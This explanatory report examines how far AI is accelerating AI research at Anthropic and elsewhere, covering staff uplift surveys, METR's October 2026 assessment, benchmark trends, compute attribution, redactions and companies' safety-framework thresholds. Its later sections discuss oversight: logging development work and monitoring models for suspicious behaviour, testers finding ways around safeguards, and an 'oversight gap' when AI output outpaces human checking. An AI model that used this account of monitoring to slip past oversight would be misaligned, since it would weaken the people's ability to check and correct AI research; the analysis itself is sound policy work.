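| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | About 130, in a Slack poll | Geometric mean 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5, mid-2026 | Staff | About 6 |
| Newest internal model, October 2026 | Users of that model, in informal Slack polls | About 12 |

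An earlier survey of fewer than 20 people, apparently about Claude Opus 4.5, had already given a median of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users. Wunan quotes these figures with suspicion. So the median was the same for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, then doubled with the next model.

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the samples and the kinds of average differ. In the Opus 4.6 survey, answers ranged from 1.3 to 8. If only one person answered 8, excluding that answer would lower the mean from 2.5 to about 2.2. A geometric mean is less sensitive to unusually high answers, but it can't correct an error that most respondents share.

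METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents judge how much faster AI makes their present tasks, rather than how much more valuable it makes their work. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about both. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2. If Anthropic's figure of 4 measures speed and the same ratio applies, the gain in value would be between 1.9 and 2.7. The difference between speed and value should be smaller in Anthropic's survey, because its wording excludes work that people do only because of AI.

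Some of the value answers were probably also too high. Seven respondents gave a value of ten or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported less uplift than any other group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the first trial and corrected for it, but they may have overcorrected or do work that AI helps with less.

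People still seem to overestimate how much AI sped them up when they look back. Respondents later put their uplift in March 2025 at 1.3. Developers in the first trial had expected almost exactly that uplift at the time, but they were slower with AI.

### Biases in both directions

In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised Anthropic's use of the 16-person survey in more detail. Anthropic had relied on the survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The key survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR objected that the lowest possible answer was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

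The survey's framing could also have influenced the answers. Its introduction told staff their answers would help rule a higher safety level in or out, and the heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 people initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic counted this as a no.

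METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but it based this on outside evidence, such as its own tests. It recommended that staff surveys use larger samples, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also doubted that staff could judge what a model they had barely used could do with better tools.

These flaws would make AI look less capable, while the error in the 2025 trial made it look more helpful. The same 16 people could therefore have overstated how much Opus 4.6 was helping them and understated how close it was to replacing a colleague. A forecaster can't correct both errors by dividing every survey result by the same number.

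METR had even less confidence in the October 2026 polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In Greenblatt's formula, labour 12 times as fast would make overall progress 2.9 times as fast, well above the roughly twofold pace METR estimated from other data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

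### Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55

When Anthropic published the fourfold figure in April 2026, Greenblatt's guess for the serial labour acceleration was about 1.55, with 1.75 for research engineering alone. He based this partly on using the models and talking to Anthropic employees. In the Redwood Research piece, he wrote that estimates from employees who had thought about the question in reasonable detail were probably closer to 1.5 than to 4.

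Greenblatt's estimate has some support from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026 that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from 5% six months earlier. Greenblatt's 1.55 makes overall progress 1.18 times as fast, an 18% speed-up. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Amodei was speaking before Mythos Preview and didn't define the speed-up precisely.

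Greenblatt would have changed his mind if Anthropic had surveyed employees who clearly understood the different notions of uplift and were interested in forecasting. He cared more about respondents' understanding and interest than about an unbiased sample. He also wanted Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent on it, and ideally to let outsiders run the survey. Credible evidence of a fourfold acceleration would have moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from four years away to about 1.3 years, mainly because it would have meant that AI was already further along than he thought.

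By November, METR's findings implied that AI was making research labour about 3.7 times as fast. If Greenblatt's April estimate was right, the gain (uplift minus one) had grown from 0.55 to 2.7 in seven months, doubling about every three months. Such growth is fast but possible, so the November figure doesn't show that his estimate was wrong.

### What eight times as much code implies

Another way to estimate uplift is to observe what researchers produce instead of asking how fast they feel. Kwa tried this in a July 2026 METR note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, which starts from the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor at Anthropic.

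Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps only with coding. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work (σ) is one, research output is the square root of code output times the square root of other output. A researcher who produces eight times as much code is then √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

One might expect a different σ to change this a lot. Higher σ makes extra code more valuable, and for a given coding speed it does raise the uplift. But if σ is low, researchers soon have enough code and move their time to other work, so code output can rise eightfold only if AI makes coding enormously faster. That frees a lot of time for everything else. If σ is high, they spend more time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code. The two effects nearly cancel:

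| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The title refers to the reason. If M is the factor by which code output has grown, the effect of σ on the logarithm of the uplift, near σ = 1, is proportional to

(ln M)² / 2 − ln M

This is zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4, and 8 happens to be close to that. The estimate becomes less robust to σ as code output grows. At 16 times the code, the same range of σ gives an uplift anywhere from 3.2 to 4.9.

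The note also gives evidence about σ. If σ were 0, researchers could use at most twice as much code, however fast they wrote it. An eightfold rise in code therefore rules out σ = 0, provided the extra code is useful.

But that condition is doubtful. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise in code by a middle value of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold rise, which implies an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

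Nate Rush, a colleague who disagreed with the note, thought the real increase in useful code might be closer to 2.5 times, which would make the uplift about 1.6. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is 2.5 for coding agents alone, and any help with other work would raise it. They disagree mostly about the quality of Anthropic's code, which the company could check by having engineers review a sample.

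The method still relies partly on human judgement. It infers the value of code from how much time researchers choose to spend on it, which works only if they choose sensibly. People who enjoy directing agents may write more code than their research needs, and Kwa suspects this problem grows as uplift rises.

### What would researchers give up?

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff, in separate questions, how much of their team's compute and how much of its headcount they would give up for three more months with the best coding agents. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. Tadepalli's objection is based on these figures.

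Asking researchers how much AI speeds them up invites them to think of the tasks it does fastest, while asking what they would give up to keep it makes them compare it with something whose value they already know. An engineer whose agents build ten unused dashboards might truthfully report a huge time saving, but she wouldn't give up a colleague to keep them. Answers about trade-offs also reflect bottlenecks, because researchers would give up little compute for agents that write code nobody can test.

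The two answers can be roughly checked against each other. A team that would give up 40% of its people to keep its agents values the agents as much as having 1.67 times as many people without them. In Greenblatt's formula, giving up 30% of compute corresponds to a serial speed-up of 1.34. These answers agree if doubling the number of researchers is worth about the same as making each of them 1.5 times as fast. This is plausible because adding researchers helps less than making each one faster by the same factor.

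Infobae reports that in another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. Taken literally, an extra engineer for each researcher would double the headcount, so the model would be worth more than the 1.67 from the other survey. The answers can still be compatible, because a newly assigned engineer may be worth less than an experienced teammate, and because Tadepalli reports that the trade-off question compared agents with GPT-5.2, a much better fallback than a 2024 model. The poll also doesn't measure how strongly researchers preferred the model, so the result could have been the same if the model were worth ten engineers.

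Answers to trade-off questions are hypothetical. Nobody at OpenAI, for example, actually had to give up any chips. METR's 349 respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but some offered more than their estimated salary. METR considers this weak evidence because the employer gets most of the benefit, not the worker. OpenAI's question avoids that problem by asking about the team's resources.

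### Does the bias cancel out?

Forecasters who know that staff overstate uplift sometimes use the trend anyway. The argument is reasonable if people make the same error every time. But "the same error" can mean different things. The developers in METR's first trial overstated their speed by a factor of 1.5, and also overstated the time saved by 39 percentage points. Both describe the same result, but they correct later surveys very differently:

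| Uplift reported by Anthropic's staff | Corrected if speed is always 1.5 times too high | Corrected if time saved is always 39 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 8.1 | 2.1 |

Between March and October 2026, the corrected gain doubles about every 3.4 months in the middle column and every seven months in the last. With a present uplift of 2, the August formula for the Automated Coder gives roughly 15 months at the faster rate and 30 at the slower one. In the first row, the gain is negative, so it has no doubling time. Applying the correction to Anthropic is a guess, since its staff use different tools from the trial's developers and have far more practice.

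The bias in researchers' estimates of their own speedup has probably changed too. Practice should reduce it, because people learn which tasks waste their time, but other changes tend to increase it. As AI improves, the gap between time saved and value gained widens. People also remember less clearly how long the old work took. An Anthropic employee who hasn't written code for five months has no recent experience to compare with, and someone supervising eight agents has to estimate how long eight jobs would have taken by hand.

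The upward trend is still credible, because code output, agents' success rates and the speedups staff reported all rose during 2026. Its speed is much less certain, and these surveys alone aren't enough evidence for a forecast that depends on a doubling time of three or four months.

METR suggests asking the same people the same questions over time, and also asking managers, who may judge the value of a team's work more accurately than its members do. It also proposes attaching real consequences to the trade-off question by asking people what they would need to be paid to go without AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. A company that also compared those people's output during that month with their earlier estimates would get a second measurement of the bias, this time for people who use agents every day.

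## Can the acceleration be measured without knowing the share?

If AI speeds up a company's research, the company's models should improve faster than they used to. An investigator can look for this change without asking employees how much AI helps them or deciding what counts as a research task. But models can also improve faster because a company hires more people or buys more chips, so the investigator still has to work out how much of the change AI caused.

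The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

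Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on headcount, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, code and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

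### From index points to "twice as fast"

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

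"Twice as fast" refers to the growth rate. On Epoch AI's index, 15 points correspond to a tenfold rise in effective compute. If a point on Anthropic's version represents the same increase, effective compute used to grow about tenfold a year and now grows about 85-fold. A year at the new pace brings about as much progress as two years at the old one.

The true uncertainty is wider than the confidence interval, which Brinsa explains covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on the assumed distribution of question difficulty. The bigger the gap in difficulty between the hardest questions and the rest, the more a model has improved when it starts answering them. Under different assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about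 equally well. Many of METR's other checks, such as leaving out certain models or benchmarks, still gave a figure near two.

The estimate also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. Infobae reports that the Claude Haiku 5.5 documentation gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Three high scores at the end of a one-year trend can make it considerably steeper.

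They may not be three independent pieces of evidence. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on the graph as two public models, so dprkay suspects that each pair is two versions of one model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

### A faster trend or one large jump?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, came from a much bigger training run than earlier Claude models. Such a run can raise capability once without changing the pace of progress afterwards. Toby Ord argues that the trend is only about 1.4 times as steep after allowing for this, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. dprkay's version, a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data well.

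Anthropic gained about 29 points in a year, compared with about 15 at its earlier rate. Roughly eight of those 29 points would have to be a one-off gain from Mythos to bring the underlying acceleration down to 1.4. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview almost six points above the line through its earlier models, while Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller and later model, was only about one point above it. Subtracting Mythos Preview's six points from the 29 leaves an acceleration of about 1.5.

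This supports Ord's reading, but it probably subtracts too much. If AI had already sped up the work that went into Mythos Preview, some of the six points should count as acceleration. Leaving out the jump is also fair only if the earlier period had no similar jump.

A jump alone no longer fits the data, because the later models kept improving quickly. Mowshowitz thinks one could still argue for a single step at Mythos using only the public models, but not after including the internal ones. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answers Ord differently, arguing that the benchmark trend was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic didn't redact. That may be true, but readers would then have to rely on METR's judgement instead of evidence they can examine.

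### Was the old pace unusually slow?

An acceleration can look large because the earlier period was slow, and METR names this as a limit of its estimate. The estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers instead of only Anthropic's. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for the difference, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is only catching up. If Anthropic tunes less for benchmarks, its own trend may be the more accurate one.

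Tadepalli used public data to check whether catching up could explain the result. According to 80,000 Hours, he expected to cast doubt on METR's finding but ended up convinced by it. His later objections mostly concern the cause of the acceleration and what will follow from it.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, could also have made earlier progress look slow by comparison. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, fit each of the three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

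Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about 11 months into METR's 19-month baseline. If the pace doubled that month and then stayed constant, the baseline would mix 11 slow months with eight fast ones, and progress after October 2025 would be 1.4 times as fast as the baseline. If the pace tripled instead, progress would be 1.6 times as fast. The initial jump in reasoning models' scores would reduce both figures, because it raises the baseline. Still, a change that happened before agents did much research could account for a good part of the measured acceleration.

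The AECI may also mismeasure progress because it consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI may have improved more slowly at open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment should get a month of computing time. But the index can also miss real gains. METR notes that the rise in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A benchmark of competition questions contains no such problems, so solving them can't raise a model's score on it.

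### Ruling out bigger training runs

Anthropic trains its models with more computing power every year, so they would have improved somewhat even without any change in its research. But training compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had also sped up.

Suppose bigger training runs normally account for half of overall progress and software for the other half. If software progress continued at its old pace, doubling the pace of overall progress would require the exponential growth rate of training compute to triple. Training compute that had grown 4.5-fold a year would have to grow about 90-fold (4.5 cubed). METR had figures for training compute in many parts of the company's work and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

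This is compatible with Ord's argument about Mythos. A company's training compute can grow steadily while the company puts a much larger part of it into one model. Benchmark scores would then jump without any acceleration in total training compute.

The finding also doesn't cover experiment compute, which Anthropic may have increased faster than usual as its researchers became more productive. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows for this and estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, not 80%.

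Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli uses, shows roughly why. Suppose AI makes research labour 2.5 times as fast and Anthropic raises experiment compute to 2.5 times its usual level. Software progress then also becomes 2.5 times as fast, which is enough to double overall progress. Going by the exponents, labour contributes 55% of the increase in software progress and compute contributes 45%. If METR's 80% includes both contributions, labour accounts for about 44% of the acceleration.

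Whether the other 36% also counts as AI's contribution depends on the purpose. AI caused that part too if Anthropic moved chips to experiments only because its researchers, with AI's help, had more ideas worth testing. But a forecaster should still separate the two parts, because a company can redirect its existing chips to experiments only once, and after that it has to buy more.

### How does METR get from the pace to AI?

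METR could measure an acceleration by comparing Anthropic with its own past. But to attribute the acceleration to AI, it needed to know how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without AI. There is no AI-free version of Anthropic to compare against, and the real company's headcount, chips, data and AI use all grew at the same time.

METR argues partly by elimination. A large acceleration would be surprising without an unusual increase in some input, because each improvement is harder to find than the last and progress depends partly on bigger training runs. METR judged that other causes, such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, could have started the acceleration in late 2025 but didn't explain why it continued. That leaves AI as the most likely explanation for most of it, but this method also attributes to AI the effect of anything METR failed to measure. Because a large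 acceleration would be surprising, one could also doubt that progress doubled at all.

Interviews give more direct evidence. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another, quoted by 80,000 Hours, said that colleagues find promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". These accounts describe a plausible way for AI to speed up research, but they don't show how large the effect is. A third researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI.

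The timing is an imperfect fit, because a model takes months to develop. The trend steepened around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code for hours on its own, but help that began then should have affected models released in 2026. For the same reason, dprkay expects a fairly long delay between a new model's arrival and its effect on later ones. METR's account is consistent with such a delay, since METR attributes much of the acceleration in late 2025 to other causes and gives AI the larger role only by October 2026.

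METR heard that AI sped up research mainly by assisting human researchers, not through fully autonomous work, though staff saw early signs of autonomous contributions in some parts of model training. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had criticised the company for overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. If METR's estimate is roughly right, a company can double its pace of research while people still choose the experiments and judge the results.

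### Eighty percent of the acceleration

The 80% figure is a share of the extra progress, not the automated share of research. Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two. AI is responsible for 80% of the additional unit, or 0.8 units. Without AI, the company would make 1.2 units a year, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast and is responsible for 40% of its current progress.

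The next table repeats this calculation for the low and high ends of METR's range. The last column uses Greenblatt's formula and Amdahl's law (σ = 0) to estimate what share of the research work AI would have to do if its labour were free and unlimited.

| Pace compared with before | Speed-up from AI | Part of current progress due to AI | Share of research work AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
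| 1.3 times | 1.2 | 18% | 41% |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 40% | 72% |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 53% | 84% |

All three rows assume that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, but the implied automated share is twice as high in the last row as in the first. AI's contribution to the acceleration and the automated share can also move in opposite directions. If Anthropic had hired nobody and AI had sped up progress by 10%, AI would have caused 100% of a very small acceleration while doing only a modest part of the work.

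The speed-up from AI is the most useful column for forecasters because they can put it directly into a model of the feedback loop without assuming anything about tasks or hours. They need the automated share only to predict how far the speed-up can rise before the remaining human work limits it.

### What the redactions remove

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on information it was not allowed to publish. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

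Readers can examine the benchmark trend, refit it and argue about Mythos, as Ord and dprkay did. They can't check the 80% figure in the same way because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not see the full report, and her inference that researchers may be about ten times as fast depends on this attribution.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to the report, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. The defence is reasonable, since a method that doubled the pace of AI progress would be valuable to any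 competitor, but it also means Anthropic has the strongest reason to withhold the evidence that forecasters need most.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Brinsa reports, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Both versions can be true, but a reader of the public one would have had little idea how close the estimate was to two.

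Mowshowitz takes the redactions as a sign that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He was not surprised by the doubling, which he thought had been obvious for some time and matched what the companies were already saying. He was more surprised that METR's team had not expected it. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but it also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. The hidden evidence therefore deserves some weight but is not conclusive.

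METR lists reasons its estimate could be too low as well as too high. Some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment ended, so an average over the year since October 2025 would understate the pace at the end of that year. Automating more research tasks could also speed up progress again.

### Measures from outside Anthropic

If AI is speeding up research throughout the industry, other companies' models should also be improving faster. OpenAI estimates its own trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 16.4 points a year, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's figures. OpenAI's trend is therefore 1.17 times as steep, far less than a doubling.

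The two results are partly compatible because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while the OpenAI figure compares one trend with another. A long-term trend can also obscure a recent change. If OpenAI's models had gained 14 points in one year and 18.8 in the next, the average would be 16.4, but the second year would be 1.34 times as fast as the first. That ratio would be close to the low end of METR's range for Anthropic and to its estimate of 1.4 for all developers. These figures support a modest acceleration across the industry better than a doubling.

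*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) uses public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, instead of benchmarks, to examine whether language models have raised the rate at which people make discoveries. Such records avoid two of the main problems with the AECI, because finding a security flaw or a new proof is useful in itself, and nobody can tune a model to discoveries that haven't been made yet.

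Counts of new discoveries are also flawed measures of AI progress. Suppose 1,000 open problems are slightly too hard for one model and slightly too easy for the next. The number of new solutions would jump from zero to 1,000 even if the second model were only a little better, then fall once AI had solved the backlog. The number of discoveries also depends on how much people spend looking for them. The finding that mathematical breakthroughs have accelerated while scores on mathematics benchmarks have not could therefore mean that benchmarks miss real progress, or that steady progress has crossed an important threshold.

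Only the record of new algorithms is direct evidence about the feedback loop. The thousands of serious security flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found show what AI research had already produced, but not that AI research itself had become faster. An acceleration in cybersecurity or mathematics is therefore consistent with METR's result but does not confirm it.

The NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to measuring AI research itself. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality in the shortest time on fixed hardware. Because the hardware and the target stay the same, each record measures an improvement in software alone. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026) classifies the contributions that humans and agents made to the speedrun, so one can compare the pace of progress with how much agents contributed. No comparable public record exists for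 training large commercial models.

The number of records agents set is still a poor measure of what they contributed. If people set ten records that each cut the training time by 5%, and agents set ten that each cut it by 1%, agents hold half the records but account for about a sixth of the total gain. Records also get harder to break as the easy improvements run out, so the pace could stay steady even as AI helps more. And agents should do best at this kind of work, a contest with a small model and an exact score.

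The speedrun can't confirm or refute the doubling at Anthropic. METR published its classification in April 2026, before Anthropic had trained the three internal models that raised the estimate to 1.9, and contestants can use only the agents available to them. But if public agents with an easily measured target did not speed up the records over the following year, that would count against the view that AI has more than doubled the pace of software progress in general. Because the contest is public, anyone could check this without trusting a company's account of itself.

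## Should companies and governments act on the share?

Critics argue that the automated share gets too much attention, since nobody measures it well and investigators can estimate the pace of progress without it. Companies and governments have to decide what should make them add safeguards or disclose more. The leading AI companies partly answer this in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that name the levels of AI capability that call for stronger precautions. None of the thresholds below is defined as a partial share of research work.

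### What the companies' thresholds measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research. One is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect a rate of improvement in capabilities that is twice what it would be without significant help from AI, and twice the best rate the company sustained over at least three model generations without such help. Automation, rather than hiring or extra computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

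As in METR's estimate, doubling refers to the growth rate. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) explains that it added the distinction in April because readers could interpret the February wording either way. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling researchers' productivity makes overall progress only 1.3 times as fast. Research labour would have to be more than five times as fast to double the rate of progress.

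OpenAI's threshold comes earlier. As Chan and colleagues quoted it in March 2026, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when its effect, compared with a 2024 baseline, equals giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. If doubling the headcount is worth about as much as making everyone 1.5 times as fast, overall progress at that level is only about 1.2 times as fast. Nearly all the OpenAI researchers polled preferred their newest internal model to such an engineer plus a 2024 model, so they seem to think it has passed this threshold.

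Chan and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. The recommendation depends on what a model could do, whether or not the company uses it that way.

| Threshold | What triggers it | Overall pace of progress at that point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI is worth an extra engineer per researcher | About 1.2 times as fast |
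| Anthropic, acceleration | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | 2 times as fast |
| Anthropic, replacement | AI could do every research job at a competitive cost | Depends on how cheap AI labour is |
| Google DeepMind | A model could significantly accelerate AI development | No figure |

### How Anthropic came to say it had met its threshold

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research and that its models did not meet the threshold. Benzinga reported that the company was less confident of this than before, partly because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed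 the threshold.

The later statements appeared in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares its three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
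- On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Between the last two versions, Cotra used METR's assessment to argue that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that this can be consistent with the filing a day later, because the documentation is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

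Letting a company act on expectations is sensible, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is over. But outsiders can hardly check a forecast they can't see, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Its redactions also kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models. Zinner found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who followed only the company's safety publications would have missed it.

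### What changes once the threshold is met

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company's older policy tied each capability level to the safeguards it would require. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause. One executive's reason was that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

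Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, and have internal testers who find more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter. For example, a company should show that even its most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, could not use its models to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally, but it does commit to delaying development if it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is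 close.

The firmest consequence is a disclosure rule for any heavily redacted risk report that Anthropic publishes on a model past the threshold. At least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version, and Anthropic must ask for public comments within 30 days. A literal reading suggests that this rule may not apply yet, because Anthropic based its determination on future models and placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold. The company separately plans outside review of its progress once it meets the threshold.

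According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic is considering further changes to the policy to preserve human control. It does not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

### Why a share makes a poor alarm

Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards once AI did 80% of a company's research tasks. A company with eight of its ten tasks automated could avoid the requirement by splitting each of the other two into five. AI would then do eight of 18 tasks, or 44%, although nobody's work had changed. Companies may also want to exaggerate the share. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warn in *When AI Builds AI* that companies may share information selectively to attract investment. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may understate automation for fear of government intervention.

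Weighting tasks by baseline hours prevents the splitting trick, but not every kind of manipulation. A company could keep a task from counting as fully automated by having someone approve each result without reading it. It could satisfy a law requiring a minimum level of human involvement in the same way.

The same percentage would also mean different things at different companies, so a regulator couldn't apply one limit to both OpenAI's success rates and Anthropic's automation index.

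Even with an agreed definition, nobody knows where to set the limit. The share at which overall progress doubles could be 57% or 81%, depending on how easily tasks substitute for one another. If it is 81%, a limit of 57% would take effect too early, when progress is only 1.4 times as fast, and a limit of 95% would take effect far too late, when progress is already almost four times as fast.

A high share can also come before most of the acceleration. Suppose AI does everything except set research directions, which takes 3% of the hours but limits the pace of all the other work. Automating this last task could greatly speed up progress but would raise the share by only three percentage points. Chan and colleagues warn about this case, and their warning applies to most measures of how much AI does.

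### What the share can show early

The share is still useful as an early sign, because companies have to use AI in research before it can speed up their models' progress. The share of Anthropic's research that AI leads rose from less than 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. In August, the company still estimated its acceleration at less than a factor of two. Someone watching only for a doubling would have seen no reason to act, although the company's research methods had changed considerably. Such a rise is a reason to investigate whether progress is accelerating, but it doesn't prove that it is.

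The share also matters for oversight, even if progress doesn't speed up. Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap can grow if AI produces more work than people can check, or if researchers lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice mistakes.

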